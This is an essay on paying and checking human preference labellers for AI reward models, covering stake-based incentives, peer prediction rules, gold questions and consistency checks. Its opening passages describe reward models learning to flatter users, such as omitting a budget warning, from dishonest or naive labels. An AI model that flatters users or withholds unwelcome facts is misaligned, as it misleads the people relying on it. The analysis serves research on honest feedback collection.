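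A labeller misreports her preference when she clicks a response other than the one she really likes. If her labels also shaped her own assistant, she would have a reason to click the one she really likes, and her label would become honest. But the developer might add her label to a pooled reward model as well.

If 60 of 100 such users privately prefer praise, but half of those 60 click the warning when nothing depends on the answer, the warning gets 70 labels. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of 0.85 in favour of the warning. If everyone answers honestly, the warning gets only 40 labels, and the praise leads by 0.41. At the same training strength as in the earlier example (β = 5), the dishonest labels multiply the odds of the warning over the praise by about 69, while the honest labels divide them by nearly 8.

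The shared model is then less likely to tell any of its users about missing rent. A rebound can teach people to avoid only the faults they notice. When a poor worker came back to a Boomerang requester, the requester could see the poor work. The woman is also worse off because of her choice, but she may not find out for months and may never connect the problem to her label.

The café is an invented case, but Anthropic's project had a related problem. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowd workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Their labels were probably honest, since a response with sources looks better to someone who hasn't tried to open them. Letting the chosen response continue the conversation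 didn't solve this, presumably because the workers had no use for the links. A user who needed the source would have clicked on the link and found that it was dead, but needing a response is much less help against flattery.

One reply is to ask people only about what they can judge. The woman knows whether a response was easy to follow and had a tone that suited her. An accountant, or an automatic comparison with a list of normal costs, could show whether it caught the gaps in her budget. Kirk and colleagues' survey gives this idea some support. Most participants agreed that qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency are important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their own values, with widely spread scores that averaged 54. A developer could therefore train a shared model to be accurate and leave more of the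 style to each user.

This works well when the qualities are easy to separate. A chatbot can give the rent warning in a friendly tone, so the woman's label on tone needn't count against the warning. It is harder when a response flatters her by leaving things out, or when a pleasant response seems more complete to her. Somebody also has to decide how much weight to give tone relative to accuracy, and they can't work that out from her labels.

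Developers could also ask for the label later. After a day, a user knows whether the recipe worked or the code ran, so she can judge what she could only guess at when she first read the answer. But fewer people would reply, and the café owner still wouldn't know about the rent.

### What it would take to give paid labellers a stake

A paid labeller who compares answers to strangers' questions and never uses the model has none of these incentives. Continuing the conversation from the response she chooses is easy to arrange, but it gives her only a small stake, because she can forget about the response when her shift ends. To have a larger stake, she would need to ask her own questions, want to use the assistant that her labels shape, and keep using it long enough to notice the difference they make.

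Suppose a project gives each labeller a month of a personalised assistant that would cost her 20 dollars, and she contributes 25 labels, roughly the average for HelpSteer3. Even if lying throughout made the assistant worthless to her, she would lose only 80 cents per label. Guessing a reviewer's taste was worth 1.50 dollars per comparison in the earlier example, so she would still gain by guessing. A year's subscription would raise the loss to 9.60 dollars per label on the same extreme assumption, but only to 96 cents if bad labels spoiled a tenth of the assistant's value.

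So for this incentive to work, a project would probably have to stop reviewers from grading the same choices, though it could still check labellers' effort with gold questions. To save money, it could let only a few randomly chosen comparisons affect the assistant, as conjoint studies often do with products, but Schramm's finding about the chance of receiving the product suggests this would weaken the effect.

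The labeller might also get what she wants more directly by writing an instruction such as "keep it short", and labels would then matter less to her. PRISM gives some reason to think instructions can't replace labels entirely, because the qualities people called important in the survey only weakly matched those they valued in conversations. Kirk and colleagues caution that the task's design may have caused some of this mismatch.

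Some labelling tasks can't give labellers a personal stake in the responses. A physicist who checks answers to textbook problems doesn't need the answers, and a lawyer who compares two letters to somebody else's landlord won't send either. Projects hire such people for their professional judgement, and an assistant that suits their personal taste would give them no extra reason to report it.

No published experiment appears to test Boomerang itself on preference labels, but PRISM's procedure could easily be adapted to do so. Researchers would tell half the participants that the model they score highest will continue the conversation, and the other half that the software will choose a model at random. Everyone would bring a question they needed to answer that day. Afterwards, all participants would choose between further responses from the same models, knowing that these choices had no consequences.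 If the first group's scores predicted those choices better than the second group's, having to continue with the model they scored highest would have brought participants' scores closer to their private opinions.

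## Paying labellers by comparison with other labellers' answers

Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's. It could give labellers a stake in their answers even if they have no use for the responses they judge. Unlike Boomerang, it doesn't depend on labellers later encountering what they rated, so they can be paid as soon as the other labellers have answered.

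The comparison normally determines a labeller's pay, but it could also determine their access to work. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reports that when OpenAI chose labellers for InstructGPT, it measured how often candidates agreed with its own researchers and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. A vendor could similarly select labellers by how often they agree with each other.

### Why paying for agreement rewards guessing

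The simplest rule pays two people when their answers match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment rules, traces it to a 2004 computer game. Two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same description, which gave researchers a cheap way to label images. But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by typing just "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

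Preference labels can have the same problem. Suppose labellers on a project prefer the longer of two responses 80% of the time, and everyone knows this. A labeller reads one pair and finds the shorter response better. Her reaction is some evidence that it is unusually good, so she now thinks the next labeller has a 40% chance of preferring it, up from 20%. If the project pays a dollar for matching the next labeller, she expects to earn 40 cents by answering honestly and 60 cents by choosing the longer response.

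Paying for agreement is safe only if each labeller, whatever her own answer, thinks her peer is more likely to give that answer than any other. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) call this condition self-dominance in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. In the example, labellers who prefer the long response meet the condition, but those who prefer the short one don't. The rule would therefore suppress the labels the developer most needs, which are those that show when a longer response isn't better.

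### Correcting for what everyone expects

The labeller who prefers the short response knows that it is more popular than its length would suggest. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published a method that rewards such knowledge by treating each label as a forecast of what another labeller will choose.

To use it, the organiser has to know how labellers' opinions are related. In the example, someone who prefers the short response should see a 40% chance that a peer will choose it too, and someone who prefers the long response should see a 15% chance that a peer will choose the short one. The organiser therefore treats a click on the short response as a 40% forecast that a peer will choose the short one, and a click on the long response as a 15% forecast. The organiser scores this forecast against a peer's actual choice. If the pay is one dollar minus the squared error, a labeller who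 prefers the short response earns 76 cents on average by clicking it and 70 cents by clicking the long one. A labeller who prefers the long response earns 87 cents on average by being honest and 81 cents by lying. But Lehmann thinks the organiser is unlikely to know these probabilities in most real applications.

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) gets the missing information from the respondents. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how everyone else's answers will divide. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. In the example, a labeller who prefers the short response expects 40% of the others to agree with her. She expects those people to predict 40% as well and the remaining 60% to predict 15%, for an average prediction of 25%. Because she expects the short response to be more common than predicted, she does best by choosing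 it, even though she thinks she is in the minority.

The Bayesian truth serum would be awkward for preference labelling. It adds a second question to every comparison, and the original version needs many respondents, whereas HelpSteer3 collected only three to five labels per pair. Lehmann describes later versions that work with two or three people but are usually more complicated.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule in 2013 that requires neither known probabilities nor predictions, provided each person answers several questions. It pays a labeller a bonus when her answer matches a peer's on the same pair of responses, and fines her when it matches the peer's answer on a different pair. The fine offsets the agreement that would have happened anyway. If the bonus and fine are each a dollar, a labeller who prefers the short response and says so earns 20 cents on average, because her peer chooses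 the short response 40% of the time on that pair and 20% of the time on others. If she clicks the long response instead, she gets the bonus 60% of the time and the fine 80% of the time, so she loses 20 cents on average. If everyone always clicks the longer response, the bonuses and fines cancel and everyone earns nothing.

This rule assumes that all the comparisons are alike before anyone reads them. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, instead base a new rule on the connections between comparisons of the same few items. For example, if people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C.

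### The bonus-penalty rule

A labeller compares responses A and B. The bonus-penalty rule brings in a third response, C, which one peer compares with B and another peer compares with A. Two answers match if both people chose the first response named in their pair, or both chose the second. For example, "A over B" matches "C over B". The labeller's pay is

2 × [1 if she matches the peer who compared C with B, otherwise 0] − 2 × [1 if she matches the peer who compared C with A, otherwise 0]

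If she prefers A to B, then A is probably a fairly strong response and B a fairly weak one. C is therefore more likely to beat B than to beat A, so she is more likely to get the bonus than the fine if she answers honestly.

Suppose the three responses have a random true order and everyone sees it without error. The labeller sees that A is better than B, which leaves three equally likely orders. Her pay in dollars would be as follows.

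| True order, best first | C against B | C against A | Pay if she reports A | Pay if she reports B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | B wins | A wins | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | C wins | A wins | +2 | −2 |
| C, A, B | C wins | C wins | 0 | 0 |

On average, the labeller earns two thirds of a dollar by being honest, loses two thirds by lying, and earns nothing by flipping a coin.

Real labellers make errors, so the rule relies on an assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this assumption, if people choose A over B more than half the time and B over C more than half the time, they choose A over C more often than they make either of those choices. The Bradley-Terry formula used in reward models has this property. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, it predicts that 73% of labellers will choose A over B, 73% will choose B over C, and 88% will choose A over C. Chen, Feng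 and Yu also assume that, before reading the responses, nobody has a reason to expect one to be better, and that the same probabilities describe every labeller's choices.

Under these assumptions, they prove that a labeller who expects her peers to be honest lowers her average pay by lying. They also prove that no strategy pays more than honesty if everyone follows it and nobody could gain by departing from it alone. One strategy, in which everyone reports the opposite of what they think, pays the same as honesty. According to an earlier result, no rule can pay more for honesty than for this reversal without extra knowledge of how opinions are distributed.

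Suppose an organiser knows only that an honest answer is more likely to match one peer's answer than another's. The researchers show that any payment that always makes honesty the best reply can then differ from the bonus-penalty rule only in its scale and in amounts that don't depend on the labeller's own answer.

The rule needs a third response, C, and people to compare it with the other two. A project that collects rankings of several responses per prompt, as InstructGPT did, would have plenty of candidates for C. A project with only two responses per prompt would have to generate another and buy more labels. The researchers' general method for adding the necessary comparisons multiplies the total number by at most six, though the extra comparisons can also serve as training data.

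### Tests on sushi and music

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on existing data, including complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. They calculated what each person would have earned on average across 100 random draws of three kinds of sushi and two peers. More than 75% of people had positive earnings when everyone's answers came from their real rankings, compared with about half when everyone answered at random. People also tended to earn less if they alone switched to random answers.

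The test favoured the rule in two ways. First, the main group were women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan and had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. The researchers chose them partly to avoid large violations of transitivity, although they report that the rule also worked in more varied groups. Second, nobody was paid by the rule, so the test compared real preferences with random answers and didn't show whether people would look for a more profitable lie. Even in this fairly uniform group, up to a quarter of people would have earned nothing or lost money by answering honestly.

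The music test used a version of the rule adapted to social networks. It pays a person when her answer matches a friend's and fines her when it matches a non-friend's, on the assumption that friends have more similar tastes. The test covered 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm and asked whether each listened to Lady Gaga. About a third did. Honest answers earned 0.37 on average, and random answers earned close to zero.

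### A labeller who knows her taste is unusual

Now suppose a labeller knows that her order of preference is the exact reverse of everyone else's. She prefers A to B, so her peers prefer B to A, and their possible orders are B-A-C, B-C-A and C-B-A. C beats B in one of these orders and beats A in two. If she honestly reports A, she has a one-third chance of matching the peer whose agreement earns the bonus and a two-thirds chance of matching the peer whose agreement brings the fine. On average, she now loses two thirds of a dollar by being honest and earns two thirds by lying.

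Most people's tastes are less extreme. If a share p of her peers have her order of preference and the rest have the reverse, honesty earns her

(2/3) × (2p − 1)

This is about 27 cents when 70% of peers share her taste, nothing when half do, and a loss of 13 cents when 40% do.

Chen, Feng and Yu recognise the problem and give the example of early adopters of phones, who want the newest technology, and late adopters, who want stability and a low price. An early adopter whose pay depends on two late adopters might gain by misreporting. They expect their assumption to be reasonable for judgements of the quality of language models' answers, where they think people broadly agree. That seems right for a question about South Africa's president, but less so for judgements about an answer's length, warmth or disclaimers. The psychiatrist who wanted chatbots to remind users that chatbots aren't professionals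 would have good reason to hide that view if he knew his colleagues disagreed.

A labeller who has unusual tastes but doesn't know it will usually stay honest, since her own reaction is her best guide to other people's. Lehmann notes that people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which would help keep them honest. The risk of dishonest labels grows as labellers learn about each other, for example if a vendor tells them which of their labels disagreed with the majority.

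The Bayesian truth serum protects some minority preferences, but only if people don't already know how common those preferences are. If everyone knows that exactly 20% of labellers prefer warm answers, that preference can't be more common than predicted, and a labeller who holds it gains nothing by reporting it.

Developers could pair labellers who have similar tastes, much as the Last.fm rule uses friends. They would need to identify similar labellers without relying on answers that labellers might have distorted. A questionnaire before the project could help, though labellers who understood the pairing method might answer it strategically too.

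### Paying for effort and setting cut-offs

The proof for the bonus-penalty rule assumes that labellers already have an opinion and care only about pay. But forming an opinion takes work, and a labeller who flips a coin instead loses nothing on average. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) addresses this with a model in which labellers decide both how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. Its assumptions about preferences match those behind reward models. The paper defines three properties a good payment rule should have, which concern effort, honest reporting and avoiding outcomes where everyone answers without information. Manyika and colleagues also propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three.

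A rough calculation shows how expensive it could be to motivate careful reading under the bonus-penalty rule. If labellers agree 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, and equal random errors explain all the disagreement, honest labels in the three-response example earn about 30 cents on average instead of 67. Suppose a labeller values her time at 30 dollars an hour and needs ten minutes to read two responses properly. The reading takes 5 dollars' worth of her time, so each bonus and each fine would have to be about 33 dollars to make it worthwhile.

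Since most of the bonuses and fines cancel out, the project would pay only about 5 dollars per comparison on average. But a careful labeller who completed 25 comparisons would have about a 15% chance of earning nothing or ending up in debt. Adding a flat 33 dollars per comparison would rule out debt but raise the average cost to 38 dollars.

Large swings in labellers' scores, and therefore in their pay, matter more to people who can't afford to lose income. They can also make lying attractive when a vendor pays a bonus only above a certain score or removes people who fall below one. Most peer prediction rules make honesty the best way to get a high average score, but not necessarily the best way to pass a threshold.

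Zhang, Pennock and colleagues illustrate this with the peer truth serum, a payment rule that awards more points for matching a peer on a rare answer. In the example with long and short responses, a match on "long" would earn 1.25 points and a match on "short" would earn 5. An honest labeller averages 1.25 points per comparison, while someone who always clicks the short response averages only 1. But the honest labeller has an 8% chance of scoring 5 on any one comparison, and the labeller who always clicks short has a 20% chance. A labeller who gets a bonus only for scoring 5 therefore does better by always clicking short.

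One solution is to pay labellers by lottery, with the score setting the chance of winning. A labeller with 60% of the maximum score gets a 60% chance of a fixed prize, so raising her average score raises her chance of winning. Honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who prefers winning to losing, but pay depends much more on luck. Dividing the comparisons into groups and holding a small lottery for each one reduces the luck.

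The researchers also designed a rule called enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many times each answer will count. For example, a project might decide that 80 of a labeller's 100 answers count as "long" and 20 as "short". If she clicks the longer response 95 times, the system picks 15 of those answers at random and treats them as "short" before comparing her answers with a peer's. She would score higher by choosing the 20 short responses herself, because her judgements are more likely than random picks to match a peer's. In simulations with 50 workers and 500 tasks, paying a bonus for high scores under this rule was the cheapest way to get a given level of effort. No people took part in the simulations, and the guarantee of honesty applies only to questions with two possible answers.

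*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simpler rule gives a similar guarantee, at least for rankings. Each labeller ranks several items, and her pay depends on how many pairs she puts in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. Paying for plain agreement is safe in the paper's model because labellers have no reason to expect any particular item to rank highly before examining it, so each labeller's own ranking is her best guess at her peer's. Ranking honestly gives her the best chance of reaching any score a vendor might require, even if some labellers are more accurate than others.

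The rule suits projects that collect rankings, and it needs only one peer who has ranked some of the same responses. In tests on simulated data and the sushi rankings, its scores also responded more strongly to answer quality, relative to random variation, than those of the other rules tested. This matters if a score decides who keeps working, because a rule can make honesty the best policy on average and still remove many honest people through bad luck. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, argue that designers should test both resistance to strategic answers and a property closely related to this responsiveness, which is linked to whether people's rewards turn out to be fair.

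However, the 2026 rule doesn't solve the problem of unusual tastes, because it assumes everyone perceives the same underlying order with varying amounts of error. It is also unreliable if labellers know their peers favour long responses.

### When everyone adopts the same bad habit

Peer prediction compares answers only with each other, so labellers can sometimes earn more by all giving the same uninformative answer than by answering honestly. Under the method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, honest labellers in the earlier example average 85 cents. If everyone clicks the longer response without reading, each earns 98 cents, and anyone who switches to honest answers loses money. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium.

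The bonus-penalty rule makes some of these habits unprofitable. If everyone always clicks the response on the left, bonuses and fines cancel out. But if everyone always clicks the longer response, their answers rank the responses in a consistent order, just as they would if length were quality. In the three-response example, each labeller then earns the full 67 cents, more than twice the roughly 30 cents that honest labellers earn when they make ordinary errors.

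The proof for the rule assumes that labellers' answers depend only on their private judgement of which response is better, so it doesn't exclude coordination on something else. Chen, Feng and colleagues state a related limit on their 2026 rule. Their proof that honesty pays better than other shared strategies applies only if people can't coordinate on some outside ordering of the items. Response length is an obvious candidate for such an ordering, because anyone can compare it in seconds.

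Labellers could also fall into a shared habit of misreporting without trying to cheat. If a whole team marks down disclaimers because of a rumour about reviewers, paying labellers for matching each other would reinforce the misreports, because someone who likes disclaimers would lose money by saying so.

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people find such habits. In their online game, each player secretly received a sweet from a randomly chosen house. One kind of house gave M&M's 20% of the time and gummy bears otherwise, and the other gave M&M's 70% of the time. Players then told a clown which sweet they received, and the clown paid them based on how their claims compared with each other. In the main experiment, 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers played for 20 or 30 rounds and saw summaries of the other players' earlier claims.

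Under the first payment rule, if the other players were honest, a player with an M&M earned about 92 cents on average by telling the truth and 67 cents by lying. A player with a gummy bear earned 90 cents by telling the truth and 57 cents by lying. But if everyone claimed to have M&M's, everyone earned $1.50.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Result |
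| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest pay for all claiming M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Equal pay for either shared claim | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
| One player gains by breaking a shared claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game ended with everyone honest |
| Shared claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game ended with everyone honest |
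| Flat payment, playing alone | $0.90 | No comparison with others | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

At most about 5% of games ended with everyone honest under either of the first two rules. The third and fourth rules mostly prevented players from settling on the same claim, but didn't get them to answer honestly instead. Only 15% to 20% of players were honest throughout in the three peer prediction groups for which Gao and colleagues report this figure. Flat pay led to much more honesty, even though it gave players no financial reason to tell the truth.

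The game was unusually favourable to flat pay because players knew which sweet they had and telling the truth took no effort, whereas a labeller first has to read two responses. Players also had the same partners every round and could follow their claims. A labelling project could hide labellers' answers from each other and change their partners constantly. The game's instructions were also written to make false claims seem acceptable. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of adding peer prediction where labellers are already mostly honest and the responses are quick to read.

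Later rules might do better. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's type of rule with two possible answers, participants who adjust their strategies in certain ways over repeated rounds will come to answer truthfully. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' result, because they tested an older family of rules, but the proof describes mathematical learners rather than people. Peer prediction can also score machines. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) rated language models' answers by how well they helped another model predict other models' answers.

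### Telling people that honesty pays

Researchers testing the Bayesian truth serum on people usually tell them that they will earn the most by answering honestly but don't explain why, so most of these trials have not really tested the payments. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it works fairly reliably. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who knew their donations would be real gave 44% of their earnings to charity. People asked hypothetically said they would give 77%, or 47% if they had been told that honesty paid.

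The effect isn't always so large. In Barrage and Lee's study, 40% of students voted for a donation when the money was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. Telling students that honesty paid lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. In Baillon and colleagues' study, it didn't change people's answers about their health, well-being and language knowledge, though it made them slightly less likely to leave a preselected answer in place.

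*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested a range of social and financial incentives on a content analysis task, which is closer to preference labelling. Workers performed better than chance overall, though their results depended heavily on the task's difficulty. According to Lehmann, telling them that honesty paid made them more accurate than a conventional scoring rule did.

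There is less evidence that the payments work without the promise. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Nobody told them that honesty paid, but they saw their scores change after each answer and claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that the peer truth serum corrected biases that combining several workers' answers couldn't remove, and raised accuracy by up to 80%. But when Frank and colleagues asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, showing them their scores added little to the effect of the promise.

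A trial by Karger and colleagues had stronger results. They paid some of their 1,284 participants for predicting the forecasts of people with excellent track records. These participants were about as accurate as those paid according to real outcomes, and more accurate than those with no incentive for accuracy. But the participants were trying to match a separate group of experts, whom they probably trusted to be right. A labeller compared with another ordinary labeller has less reason to think that the truth is the best guess at the other's answer.

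Lehmann describes the evidence for these payment rules as "limited and generally weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The main obstacle is that people can't respond to incentives they don't understand. Paying for plain agreement is easy to explain but often rewards guessing, and the rules that correct this are harder to explain.

A vendor could tell labellers that they will earn more by answering honestly, which would cost almost nothing and might work well on a short project. But this would be false for a labeller who knew that her tastes were unusual, and for anyone whose colleagues had all started clicking the longer response. Labellers who stayed for months would have time to find this out, and might then stop trusting the vendor's other instructions.

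## Making future work or influence depend on checked label quality

A project can also check some of a labeller's work directly and use the result to decide whether she gets a bonus, a place on the next project, or more weight for her labels in the training data. Unlike peer prediction, this doesn't require her colleagues to be honest. But most preference labels have no correct answer to check against, so projects compare them with a substitute, such as an expert's opinion or the labeller's own earlier answer. Labellers then have a reason to match the substitute even when it differs from their real opinion.

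### How many labels a company has to check

*How Humans Help LLMs* models a labeller's effort as the share η of comparisons she reads properly, and assumes she flips a coin on the rest. The company wants to know η but sees only her choices. In the paper's example, the company expects labellers to read 95% of comparisons properly and penalises those who read less than 80% properly.

The usual check is expert review. An expert labels some of the same comparisons, and the company counts how often the two labels match. In the model, the expected match rate is

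(1 + cη)/2

where c is the alignment between careful labellers and the expert. It is 1 if they always make the same choice and 0 if their choices are unrelated. If 72% of careful labellers and 72% of experts would favour the same response in each pair, c is only about 0.2, because two careful people will still often land on opposite sides.

When c is 0.2, a careful labeller who reads every comparison matches the expert 60% of the time, and a skimmer who reads 80% of them matches 58% of the time. If the company will tolerate a 5% chance of passing the skimmer and a 20% chance of failing the careful labeller, an expert would have to check about 3,700 comparisons per labeller, according to the standard sample-size formula.

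An alignment of 0.2 is low but plausible. Anthropic's crowd workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, which implies an alignment of 0.26 if the workers read everything.

The paper's own estimates are lower. On three of four public datasets, a company would need to check 100 to 500 comparisons per labeller to reach a reasonable error rate. On the fourth, where most choices were clear, it would need to check far fewer. These are best-case figures, because they assume the company knows what share of people would prefer each response. Even so, checking a few hundred of the 1,000 comparisons a labeller might complete in a week would be expensive. The company could have the experts do the labelling instead, but it would still need a way to check their labels.

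The paper proposes a self-consistency check, in which the labeller unknowingly sees some comparisons twice. The expected rate of matching answers is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the share of comparisons on which even an attentive labeller is in effect guessing. If δ is 10%, a careful reader repeats her answer 95% of the time and the skimmer 86%. That gap is much easier to detect, and about 70 repeated comparisons are enough.

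The advantage depends heavily on how much careful people waver. If people were fully attentive both times, the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s three-day retest implies a δ of 64%. The table compares this case with the others, using the same error rates throughout. It also includes an alignment of 0.45, which the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers implies if they all read carefully.

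| Check | Matches at full attention | Matches at 80% attention | Checked comparisons per labeller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert review, alignment 0.2 | 60% | 58% | about 3,700 |
| Expert review, alignment 0.45 | 73% | 68% | about 640 |
| Repeated comparisons, 10% guessing | 95% | 86% | about 70 |
| Repeated comparisons, 64% guessing | 68% | 64% | about 1,100 |

The last row suggests that 70 repeats is optimistic for close comparisons. The researchers who ran the retest found slight preferences so unstable that they dropped them and built their reward model from 291 comparisons with clear preferences. The row doesn't show that expert review would beat repeats, since the InstructGPT and retest figures come from different tasks. On the same material, people should normally agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with others.

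Even 70 repeats would be too many for a lot of labellers. The average contributor to HelpSteer3, for example, has 19 to 32 published labels. With 70 repeats, one careful reader in five would still fail. Reducing that to one in twenty would take about 107 repeats, which would be worth it if people who failed would lose their place on the project.

### Someone who never reads can be perfectly consistent

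A labeller who always picks the longer response gives the same answer every time she sees a pair, so she scores 100% on a self-consistency check, while the careful reader scores 95%. The effort model does not account for labellers like her because it assumes that people who don't read choose at random.

The labeller who marks down every disclaimer to please a reviewer would also pass, and one who copies a chatbot's choice usually would too. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a more innocent case, in which a labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative when the project means emotionally supportive. Her answers will be as stable as anyone's, so the project has to investigate how labellers interpret its criteria to find her. Swapping the two responses on the second showing would expose someone who always clicks the left one, but not someone who chooses by length.

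A reward for consistency can even cause misreports. Suppose the sourdough labeller picks the warm response on Monday, sees the same pair on Thursday and now prefers the terse one. If she recognises the pair, she has a reason to repeat her first answer, because an honest one would not match it. Showing the pair again sooner would leave less time for her opinion to change but make her more likely to remember her first answer.

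Still, unlike expert review, a self-consistency check doesn't penalise unusual tastes. Suppose a labeller's preferences tend to oppose the expert's, with an alignment of −0.2. If she reads everything and answers honestly, she matches the expert 40% of the time. She could raise that to 50% by flipping a coin, and further by guessing what the expert would say. She loses nothing by reporting her own taste under a self-consistency check.

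Expert review therefore suits projects that want labellers to apply the designers' guidelines, since agreement with a well-informed expert is close to that goal. For questions of taste, self-consistency checks are useful only for catching people who click at random.

Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest weighting responses by their stability, excluding those that fail every consistency test and giving suitable weight to those that pass some. If a project applied this to labellers rather than individual responses, a person who always picks the longer response would gain influence over the model at the expense of people who sometimes change their minds.

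### Turning a check into a bonus

*How Humans Help LLMs* compares two simple ways to pay labellers based on checks of their work. Under a binary contract, a labeller gets a fixed bonus on top of her base pay if enough of her checked answers match. Under a linear contract, her pay rises steadily with the share that match. The paper compares both with an ideal case in which the company can see how attentive she is and pay her accordingly.

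The company's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the binary contract and 1/n under the linear one, where n is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its previous size with a binary contract and to 25% with a linear one. The paper proves that no contract can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than 1/n.

The binary contract does worse because a labeller who is comfortably above the pass mark gains almost nothing from reading more, so she reads less until she is only just above it. She then sometimes misses the bonus through bad luck, and the company has to pay her more to accept that risk. If the company adds checks, her score becomes more predictable and she can safely move even closer to the mark. Earlier theoretical work found binary bonuses to be the best choice, but it assumed that workers choose from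 a fixed list of effort levels, whereas real labellers can always read slightly less.

For labellers who care only about their average pay, the linear contract achieves the ideal with any number of checks. But a weak check makes the necessary payments much larger. Suppose again that reading two responses properly takes 5 dollars' worth of a labeller's time, and the project pays her only for matches.

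With repeated comparisons and 10% guessing, reading raises a labeller's chance of a match from 50% to 95%, so each match must be worth about 11 dollars to make reading worthwhile. A careful labeller then earns about 10.60 dollars per comparison. With expert review and an alignment of 0.2, reading raises her chance only from 50% to 60%, so each match must be worth 50 dollars, and she earns 30 dollars per comparison. In theory, the company could recover the excess by charging labellers to take part, but no real project is likely to do that. Under the repeat check, a labeller who always clicks the longer response gets the full 11 dollars without reading.

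These results describe labellers in a mathematical model. The researchers used real preference datasets to estimate how informative the checks would be, but they didn't pay anyone under either contract.

### Gold questions

Researchers have run an experiment that paid real bonuses for gold questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for choosing these questions. The answer should be certain, because the answer to a close call doesn't show whether a labeller read carefully or guessed. The question should also look like all the others, because labellers who can spot it will save their effort for it.

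To find such questions cheaply, the researchers pick the comparisons where an existing reward model's predictions are most confident. They suggest that human experts then remove any doubtful ones. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's predictions matched more than 90% of the recorded labels among the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

For the experiment, they recruited 90 people through Prolific. Each person made nine comparisons, judging which of two responses was safer, and two of the nine were gold questions. Anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like ordinary comparisons. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response for the bonus, a common kind of attention check in surveys.

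| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven comparisons, people who got both gold questions right | Accuracy, people who missed at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks like an ordinary comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

People who passed did better work in both groups, so even two gold questions gave some information about the quality of people's work. Liu and colleagues conclude that the disguised questions identified good labellers better, because the gap was 11 percentage points rather than 7. But with 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone was offered a bonus, so it is also unclear whether it made anyone more careful.

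The researchers could score the other seven comparisons because those also had fairly clear answers. The experiment therefore shows that people who are careful on one clear comparison tend to be careful on others, but not whether they also give their real opinions on questions of taste.

Gold questions reward attention and agreement on points that nearly everyone accepts. They work well alongside questions of taste if labellers know that only clear-cut comparisons affect their pay. The psychiatrist who wants chatbots to say they aren't professionals could then express that preference freely, as long as he also rejected a response with a dangerous dosage. If he suspected that disputed comparisons also counted, he would go back to guessing the checker's opinion.

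A project can also choose gold questions that expose particular shortcuts. For example, a long, fluent answer that names the wrong president would catch labellers who judge by length. If there were only two such questions, thousands of contractors would soon learn to recognise them. Liu and colleagues recommend a few dozen to a hundred, because labellers can defeat a small set more easily.

They also defend the pass mark. A linear contract wastes less money, but a pass mark lets a company be more certain how attentive its labellers will be.

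### When a chatbot can pass the check

Gold questions chosen by a reward model catch labellers who click at random, but they probably miss those who ask a chatbot which response is better. The questions are, by design, the comparisons on which an AI model is most confident, so a chatbot is likely to answer them correctly.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that this kind of problem gets worse as AI improves. It studies workers who see an AI system's suggested answer and can approve or check it. If the AI is wrong with probability p, a worker who approves everything is right with probability 1 − p. Checking can raise her accuracy by at most p, so she gains less from checking as the AI gets better.

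Suppose a project pays a worker for each correct answer, and checking the AI's answer takes $1 worth of her time and catches every error. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, she needs at least $5 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 2% she needs $50, and at 0.2% she needs $500.

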